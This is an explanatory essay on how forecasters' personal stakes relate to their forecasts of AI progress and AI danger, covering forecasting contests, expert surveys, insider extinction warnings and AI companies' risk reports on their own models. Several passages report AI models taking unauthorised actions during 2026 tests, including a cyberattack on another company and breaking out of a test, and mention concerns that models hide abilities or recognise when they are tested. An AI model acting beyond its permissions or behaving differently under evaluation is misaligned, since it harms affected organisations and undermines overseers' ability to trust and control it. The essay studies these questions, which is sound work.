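The complaint that AI systems copy market prices is harder to use in defence of human forecasters, because the superforecasters did not clearly beat those prices either. ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, largely repeated it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 out of 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the possibility that newer systems do the same in a more elaborate way. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), tested this by comparing each forecaster on ForecastBench with the price it was shown. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price and none was demonstrably better, including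 the two that came closest, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

Good Judgment replies that its forecasters regularly beat the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. In September 2025 they gave a 100% chance of a cut while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But one correct forecast is weak evidence, and a full record of the company's forecasts of Fed decisions, including any that were wrong, would be better.

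Good Judgment's use of ForecastBench has also shifted slightly with the results. In April 2026, when superforecasters were still ahead, it called their lead on market questions striking and listed the comparison's faults in the same article. In July, when the lead had gone, it described the comparison as a race that ended two years ago. It had already raised its main objections in April, so the change was in emphasis. The company also cited Metaculus for the claim that professionals had beaten AI "by a large margin", which was accurate until mid-2025 but does not describe the 2026 seasons.

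People who profit from AI forecasting have the opposite stake. Start-ups such as Cassi and FutureSearch gain if customers believe that AI can compete with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a change of mind. De Neufville, an experienced human forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed this view in August 2026, when he was working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. His reasons have nothing to do with the company. The main ones are that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour and doesn't need to replace analysis with intuition. He also says that the recent contests were closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. The Metaculus scores moved in the same direction as his opinion, so learning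 from the evidence is enough to explain why he changed his mind.

The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides said in advance what result would change their minds. Good Judgment has partly done this by proposing a contest with continuous updating, questions from real decision-makers, and public scores for both humans and machines. If AI won such a contest and the company then found new reasons to discount it, the company's stake in the outcome would be a more convincing explanation for its doubts.

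### AI researchers on their own work

Automated AI research could put an AI researcher out of work, but it would also vindicate her field and might make any shares she holds in an AI company very valuable. It is therefore hard to say in which direction theory would predict her forecasts to err.

The best-known early survey dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred AI researchers when machines would be able to do various jobs. The median researcher expected machines to match surgeons in the 2050s, but thought it would take more than 80 years for them to replace AI researchers. Professional pride is one explanation. Another is that people know the hard parts of their own job better than those of other jobs. The respondents may also have reasoned that a machine able to do AI research could soon learn everything else, so their own job would be among the last to be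 automated.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that such surveys have since moved towards earlier dates. But the LEAP panel still underestimated AI progress in late 2025. In its fourth survey, between 20 November and 20 December, the institute asked about a benchmark of difficult programming problems, because AI that writes good code could speed up AI research. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

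The test was small, though. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's article noted that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three. Experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. But in an earlier study, the institute had also found that both superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Superforecasters don't lose their jobs when AI improves at mathematics exams, so having a stake in the outcome can't be the main cause of an error that both groups share.

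By spring 2026 the panel was forecasting faster AI progress, and actual progress was still keeping pace. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. When the panel's eighth survey began on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast.

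The same experts still gave distant dates for their own full replacement. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for at most five times the cost. These occupations would include AI research, mathematics and forecasting. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and if so expected that agreement in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. These are forecasts of when the panel will agree, so a cautious panel would push the dates back even if the technology arrived earlier.

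The panel also forecast entry-level hiring at the 15 largest technology companies, where people with up to one year of experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but only 7% in late 2025. The median expert expected 7.8% at the end of 2040, and the median superforecaster 10%. The experts, who are closer to the industry, were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. Few of the experts are junior programmers, however, and some respondents blamed the economy rather than AI for the lack of openings.

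### Mathematicians before and after 2026

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to check, because a problem is either open or solved. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

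The panel's forecasts up to 2030 are close to what the history of human mathematics alone would suggest, assuming AI takes part in whatever progress occurs. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that someone would solve another is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof of half of another, the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. One success is weak evidence against a 10% forecast, but many problems outside the prize list were also resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the LessWrong forum, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all the years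 from 1992 to 2025. These 32 are not independent tests, though, because they all followed from one change in what AI could do.

Forecasters in LEAP who gave low forecasts often pointed to the nature of the work. One mathematician contrasted olympiad problems, which gifted students solve in an afternoon with known techniques, with prize problems that "can consume entire careers without a solution". Another specialist thought AI of that kind could not do such creative work at all. The president of the Clay Institute had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about the problems. Forecasters who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of them.

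Hassabis and the Clay president each predicted what suited his position. Hassabis's forecast was about the Navier–Stokes equations, so the Riemann proof doesn't confirm it, but he judged the pace of progress better than the president did. He also knew what his own laboratory was working on, which outsiders did not.

A low forecast didn't always mean doubt about AI. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award of a prize, and many panel members gave this as a reason why 2027 and 2030 were almost impossible however AI progressed. Someone who read the question that way could say 5% and still expect a proof in 2026. Others disagreed about how much AI help counts as "substantial".

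The panel's report doesn't give a separate median for mathematicians, so the low forecasts it quotes may not be typical of the profession. At least one leading mathematician forecast faster progress than the panel did. Terence Tao wrote in 2023 that AI of 2026 would, when used properly, be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. He had a lot of status to lose, but he had also experimented with the tools.

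Younger mathematicians quickly became more pessimistic about their careers once the results arrived. Three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the share might have been higher a week later.

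These respondents differed from the adults who expected AI to reduce jobs in general but not to make their own obsolete. Their answers are also some evidence against a strong form of denial, because these people have trained for years in a skill they can't easily sell elsewhere. But the survey is limited as evidence about accuracy. The 70% is the share who became less hopeful, and it doesn't measure how much less. Worried people may have been more willing to reply. A student may also expect to leave because the work has become less satisfying, which is more a plan than a prediction. Jobs can outlast the tasks that seemed to define them, as has happened in radiology, and universities pay mathematicians to teach as well as to prove theorems.

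The researchers could turn the survey into a proper test by asking each of the same 268 people for the percent chance that they will hold an academic post in 2030, then counting how many do. They could also ask these people's professors to make the same forecasts about them. Tenured professors have invested more in the subject but face less risk of dismissal, so a difference between the two groups' forecasts could help to separate the fear of losing an income from the fear of losing an identity.

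### The Go players and old evidence

In early 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol agreed to play five games against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo for a $1 million prize, and he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1 that March. After Lee's first defeat, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, said that AlphaGo could not beat him. Ke lost all three of his games against it in May 2017.

Lee had sensible grounds for his forecast, though pride may have contributed, and players have reasons to sound confident before a match. The only serious AlphaGo games he could study were from October 2015, against the European champion, a much weaker professional. Other strong players also thought the program was not yet at Lee's level. It then improved for five months, but Lee had no newer games to study. Shortly before the match, after hearing more about how AlphaGo worked, he said he might not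 win 5–0.

People who stood to gain from AI progress had also underestimated its pace. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional. He would have been delighted to see it happen sooner, and it took less than two years.

Out-of-date evidence would explain much of the difference between Lee and the superforecasters. Superforecasters could follow AI systems' scores on a public leaderboard that the institute updated continually, while Lee had a handful of old games. They had also learned from tournaments to change their forecasts often. The panel's mathematics forecasts were in between, since its members had seen AI win olympiad medals but not solve a famous open problem. To find out whether having a stake also affects accuracy, a researcher would have to compare insiders and outsiders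 who had seen the same recent results. LEAP could do this by showing all its members the latest scores before they answered.

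## What AI company insiders and outsiders forecast about AI danger

Most forecasts of AI progress since 2022 have been too low, and the heads of AI companies, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate, came closest. Forecasts of AI danger are much harder to judge because researchers can't check most of them and forecasters have incentives to overstate or understate the danger. In September 2026, Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill everyone, although the company was about to sell shares. Marketing, selection or better information might explain their statements, but denial can't easily do so.

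"Danger" here mainly means the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from people, because most surveys cover that risk.

### Stakes on both sides

Hinton and the radiologists had opposite stakes, whereas AI developers have mixed ones. They profit if their systems look powerful and suffer if the systems look harmful, and the same ability can make a system look both. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It said it would soon release the model widely, but would at first give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity features. A customer could read this as a warning or as an advertisement. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast and governments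 that their models are not unacceptably risky.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange that autumn. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported beforehand that the company's value could approach $2 trillion. Suppose an employee owns $2 million in shares. An accident that cut the price by a third would cost her about $670,000, so she has a motive to hope, and perhaps believe, that accidents are unlikely. But if she warns that the company's models are becoming too powerful to control, investors may pay more attention to the power than to the warning. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), some critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using such warnings to hype their products, in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the companies already in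 the lead.

Safety researchers gain standing, grants and jobs if the danger is large. But many of them work for AI companies and own shares in them, as their colleagues do, and a halt to AI development might end research they enjoy. Some supporters of fast development also hope that AI will cure diseases in time to help them or their parents, which gives them a non-financial reason to play down the risk.

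Critics of the industry can also have a stake if they have built a reputation on the claim that people overrate AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI hype, called that forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025. Schmidt turned out to be right, but Marcus may have judged the evidence differently for reasons unrelated to his reputation.

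Extinction would also kill the forecasters, so nobody is neutral. Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts that most of the public, who can do little about the danger, will deny it. Rigoli's model predicts that AI developers, who can do something about it, will be too alarmed.

### Motives that fit any forecast

Explanations based on forecasters' motives are too easy to reverse. An observer can say that managers who call their company's model safe want customers, and that managers who call it dangerous want it to look powerful. The same reasoning would discredit climate scientists, nuclear weapons experts and anyone else who studies a threat for a living. If motives can explain every possible forecast, they don't help to identify the biased ones, and a forecaster with a bad motive may still be right.

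Insiders' stake in their company is a useful explanation for their forecasts only if it leads to predictions that could be wrong. If insiders warn about AI danger as marketing, they should sound more worried in public than in private, and their warnings should get stronger before a share sale and weaker after it. If insiders are in denial, they should be less worried than outsiders who have the same information, and become more worried after they leave the company.

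Forecasters can also be wrong about a company's motives. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed a survey that asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise, during 2025, its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. Epoch AI thinks some respondents gave low estimates because they expected the company to report less danger than it found, to avoid unwelcome attention. OpenAI raised all three of its ratings.

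### Who was right about progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the specialists were experts in fields relevant to the threats, such as AI and pandemics. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

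By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on academic tests, and the fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given a 24.6% probability to what happened on these questions, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%.

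The specialists' lead on AI may be weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median specialist had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The specialists forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting faster progress made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply forecasting that nothing would change.

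The 421 respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed made their forecasts around the start of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, though usually for no more than five years. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

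| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

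These forecasters did well on most of the tests but underestimated revenue by nearly half. They expected the public to worry more about AI than it did, perhaps because they were so worried themselves. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid and dangerous acceleration of AI research. All three organizations might want to show that people with such views forecast well, but anyone can check the outcomes.

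Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were the only group that was generally too optimistic, though just slightly. Todd suggests that expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

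The leaders overestimated how fast AI would progress, an error that favors them because investors and customers pay for fast progress. But people with less to gain underestimated it by more. As in the coin example, inside knowledge seems to have outweighed the bias. The leaders also decide what their companies build, so they can influence the outcome they forecast, like the runner who expects to win because she trains hard.

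AI researchers also had a stake in their field's success, yet many forecast very slow progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, but AI did so in 2026.

Todd's comparison is informal, and he doesn't say that he collected every public statement by every company leader. He also has an interest in concluding that the optimists were right, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. In his favour, he scores his own forecasts too, and reports that he gave AI a 7% chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027. The larger weakness is that the forecasts he compares all cover one period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone with high expectations would have scored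 well. Hinton also had high expectations in 2016, when he thought AI would make radiologists redundant, but they are still working.

### From progress to danger

A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on both the chance that AI becomes very powerful and the chance that powerful AI does terrible harm. People often argue that those who were right about AI's progress should be listened to about its dangers, but being right about progress doesn't show that someone can accurately forecast the harm.

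Suppose a sceptic sees a 40% chance that AI will surpass human experts by 2040, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the overall risk is 0.4%. An alarmed colleague puts the two chances at 80% and 15%, for an overall risk of 12%. If AI surpasses the experts in 2030, the colleague's forecast of progress was better. But once both update their estimates of the overall risk, the sceptic's rises only to 1%, while her colleague's rises to 15%. Most of their disagreement was about what powerful AI would do, and its arrival doesn't settle that.

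The tournament's median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The superforecasters had underestimated progress more, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had correlations close to zero with all their estimates of long-term risks, so the more accurate participants were not noticeably more worried. Similarly, Epoch AI's respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

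Nardo (*Forecasting alpha is running out*, 2026) adds that how AI turns out increasingly depends on politics and culture, which good forecasters of technology have a worse record of predicting. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*. In 2021 he correctly forecast chatbots, then AI that writes out its reasoning, then AI agents. He also forecast a surge of AI propaganda and a splintering of the internet into ideological blocs, which mostly did not happen. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. A catastrophe would depend partly on how governments and companies respond to early warnings, which is the kind of question these forecasters have found hard.

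The few scored forecasts that come closer to danger are about OpenAI's risk ratings. Epoch AI's median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. So a group unusually worried about extinction had not been worried enough about these nearer dangers. But three related events are too few for a firm conclusion, and OpenAI decided the outcomes itself.

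If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and survival is only weak evidence of who was right. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years gives survival a 90% chance, while one who gives extinction 0.5% gives survival 99.5%. If humanity is still here after ten years, an onlooker who had thought the two equally likely to be right should be only about 52.5% sure that the second was. Even if the first is right, there is a 90% chance that humanity survives and most people think the warning was foolish.

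### Estimates of extinction

A 2022 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and the median answer was 5%. When a later question specified that humans would lose control of advanced AI, the median was 10%. Nolan points out that company insiders now give similar figures. The researchers answered before ChatGPT and the boom in AI companies' valuations, so that boom can't have produced their estimates.

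When the survey's organisers repeated it in 2023, the median was again 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The two tournament groups gave lower figures than two safety researchers who spoke out.

| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |
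| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Death of all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |

The figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different events and dates. Hubinger's estimate is the most striking because it covers a single decade but is about twice the median researcher's estimate for all time.

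The main surveys publish a single median for the whole field, so they don't show whether people at AI companies are more or less worried than academics. The available data cover opinions more than probabilities. In one survey of researchers, 40% thought that AI should not be developed as fast as possible and 29% thought that it should, and people who worked in the industry were more permissive towards AI companies on at least one question (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These opinions don't reveal how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is, because someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably want to slow down, while someone who sees a 10% chance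 might want to continue if she thinks a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first.

Survey results depend heavily on who agrees to answer. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, 2,778 responded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, said he declined because many questions took the danger for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the median is too high. Before a public event at Harvard on the danger from AI, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60% among the audience, who had chosen to attend.

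Knowledge of AI safety also complicates the comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. They may be complacent because they haven't studied the arguments, or they may never have studied them because they doubted from the start that there was a problem.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

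Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear privately than they do to the press. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, but worried that competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks.

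Two Anthropic employees who kept their jobs backed him. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine insiders and other experts within two days. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda called a 10% risk "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible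 loss of control "in the very near term".

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement mentions "a real risk" that AI will outrun people's ability to control it but gives no probability, so people with very different forecasts could have signed it.

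In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her sources were more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

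Mills's sources and Marks disagree about how worried the people at the top are. Marks was describing his impression of colleagues in general, and senior researchers may be more worried than junior ones while the executives above them are less worried. When Feynman asked NASA's managers and engineers to put a number on the danger, the managers gave much lower estimates. Nobody has published such numbers for an AI company's executives and engineers.

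### How much insiders' alarm counts

Insiders who were simply in denial would not warn that their own product may be catastrophic. Hubinger and Marks do, even though they would gain from reassuring the public, if only because a frightened government might restrict their employer. Their warnings are good evidence that a stake in AI's success does not force people to play down the danger, but weaker evidence that the danger is as large as they think.

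Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. They see models months before release, and an Anthropic mathematician used one of these to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They had also just learned that models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions during tests in 2026, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Both companies paused some training to investigate. A forecaster with nothing to gain would also have become more worried after that summer, though an employee who sees a model break out of a test learns more about what it can do than about whether such failures will end in extinction.

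Marketing explains some of the warnings less well than others. Calling a product dangerous can make it sound impressive, but admitting that the company has no plan to control the next one does not. Coxon also claims that executives are calmer in public than in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing, though he is only one witness and had fallen out with the industry.

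It is less clear whether the timing of the warnings supports the marketing explanation. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported similar concerns more than two years before Anthropic listed its shares, and *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) described another round of warnings in February 2026. The loudest warnings did come in the weeks before the listing, as the marketing explanation predicts, but they also came soon after the hacking incidents. Mills found employees still alarmed in November, after Anthropic's sale but before OpenAI's.

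Self-interest explains company leaders' calls for a slowdown more easily than it explains individual employees' warnings, because a limit on every company's progress could protect the companies already in front. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that several chief executives began calling for a slowdown soon after Coxon resigned, and that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". The calls could still be sincere, since a leader who fears both the technology and the competition would want a limit that applies to everyone.

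A warning is more convincing if the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon gave up his job and, according to Winnerman (2026) in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, stock options shortly before the listing, which would make his sincerity hard to doubt. Hubinger and Marks risked less, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety and tolerates such statements from its staff. But sincerity rules out only strategic misreporting, and Coxon's forecast could be sincere and still inaccurate.

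Who joins and leaves an AI company can make its staff look alarmed or complacent even when nobody changes their mind. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so its employees may have been alarmed before they had any inside information. When worried employees leave, the effect is the opposite. Suppose a hundred engineers put the risk at 10% on average, and the ten most worried, who average 50%, resign. The remaining ninety would average 5.6%. A staff survey would then seem to show that working at the company makes people complacent, while a journalist who interviewed only those who had left would get an average of 50%.

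Silence has a similar effect, because employees with valuable shares may prefer to say nothing and reporters mostly hear from people who want to talk. The two dozen people who spoke to Mills, or to a colleague who passed on their views, come from companies with thousands of employees. Even the 1,171 signatures show only that the concern is widespread, since nobody knows how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign.

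We can't infer employees' beliefs about extinction from their investments either. Mortgage bankers' home purchases were informative because a crash would cost them money, but an AI employee who expects extinction loses nothing extra by keeping her shares, since no other investment would pay out. Share sales might reflect fears of a smaller disaster that would ruin the company, but people also sell shares for other reasons, such as buying a house. The prospectus a company publishes before it lists is also a poor guide to what its managers believe. Companies must by law disclose risks and may be sued for leaving one out, so their lawyers have reason to mention dangers that the managers think remote.

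### Before and after joining

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same people for their estimates before and after they join or leave an AI company. Suppose university researchers who join a company put the risk at 11% two years later, while those who stay at university put it at 8%. If both groups started at 6%, the news of those two years probably raised everyone's estimate by two points, and working at the company may account for the other three. But if those who joined started at 9% and those who stayed started at 6%, both groups rose by two points and the whole gap comes from selection.

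People who leave AI companies would provide a further test. If their confidential estimates stay the same while their public statements become more alarming, they were probably keeping quiet as employees. If their confidential estimates rise soon after they leave, without any important news about AI, their stake in the company may have been distorting what they believed. Resignations are not random, so researchers should give more weight to people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's move to another city.

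Murphy and colleagues' expert panel could record when its members change employers, but few are likely to move in any one year. A panel made up mainly of AI company staff would produce results faster.

Researchers could also use OpenAI's share sale, which Nolan reported in September had slipped towards 2027, to test whether a financial stake affects forecasts. They could ask OpenAI's employees for confidential estimates now and again once the employees can sell their shares, and ask the same questions at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's shares have traded publicly for more than 20 years. Both groups would see much the same news about AI, but only OpenAI's employees would have a sudden change in what they could gain. If the estimates changed at OpenAI but not at DeepMind, the stake would be a likely cause.

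Forecasts of extinction still couldn't be checked against an outcome, so the surveys should include questions about whether smaller dangers will occur by a fixed date. For example, they could ask how likely it is that a leading developer will report, by the end of 2027, that one of its models broke out of a test and entered another organisation's computers. Employees could affect the outcome for their own company's models by adding safeguards or not reporting an incident. Asking them about competitors' models too would show whether they judge the danger differently when the failure would be another company's.

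## AI companies' risk reports on their own models

AI companies profit from their models, and their own employees write the published reports on how dangerous those models are. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment (AI acting against people's intentions) as low. An outside critic who read the evidence tentatively agreed but rejected the company's judgment about another danger. A company's financial stake could influence such a report at every step without anyone lying. Showing that it did would require an independent estimate of the same risk.

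A company's report on its own model's risks can affect its business directly, unlike an employee's personal estimate of extinction risk. If the company finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold the company set, it may have to delay the release or restrict what customers can do. At least 12 companies had published or announced policies for testing and controlling their most capable models by November 2025, according to a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Many of the measures in these policies are voluntary.

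### From a list of harms to a rating

A company chooses which harms to assess. Most of the policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts on its own. The company doesn't rate the harms it leaves out, and staff who are proud of a product may find some harms too far-fetched to include. The company also chooses which models and dates to cover. Anthropic's August 2026 report included "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models, and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers that a long delay at the current pace of AI.

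Next, the company sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* update found no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or which abilities would create that much risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated two thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds they wrote for models that did not yet exist. But when they do, they usually know roughly how their newest models perform, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient.

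Test results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it later allowed several attempts, the score was about 0.72. Other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people look harder for flaws in unwelcome results, so a team relieved by a low score would be less likely to keep trying than a team suspicious of it.

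The company must then judge what its tests have missed. Anthropic's August report lists several possibilities, including that its models may have hidden abilities it underestimates and may recognise tests more often than it believes. No formula converts such doubts into extra risk, so careful people could disagree about whether to raise the rating or only mention the doubts.

Finally, the company states a level of risk, usually in words. In its August report, for example, Anthropic describes severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general as "very unlikely", and itself as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. One reader might take these phrases to mean 2% and 60%, which puts the risk of a catastrophe by this route at 0.8% at most (2% × 40%). Another might just as reasonably take them to mean 5% and 50%, which puts it at 2.5% at most, about three times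 as high.

### What "low" has meant

Anthropic called the overall risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". In April 2026 it described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. The document accompanying Mythos 5 originally rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, then raised the rating to "low" in August because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In September it explained that these incidents had increased its uncertainty.

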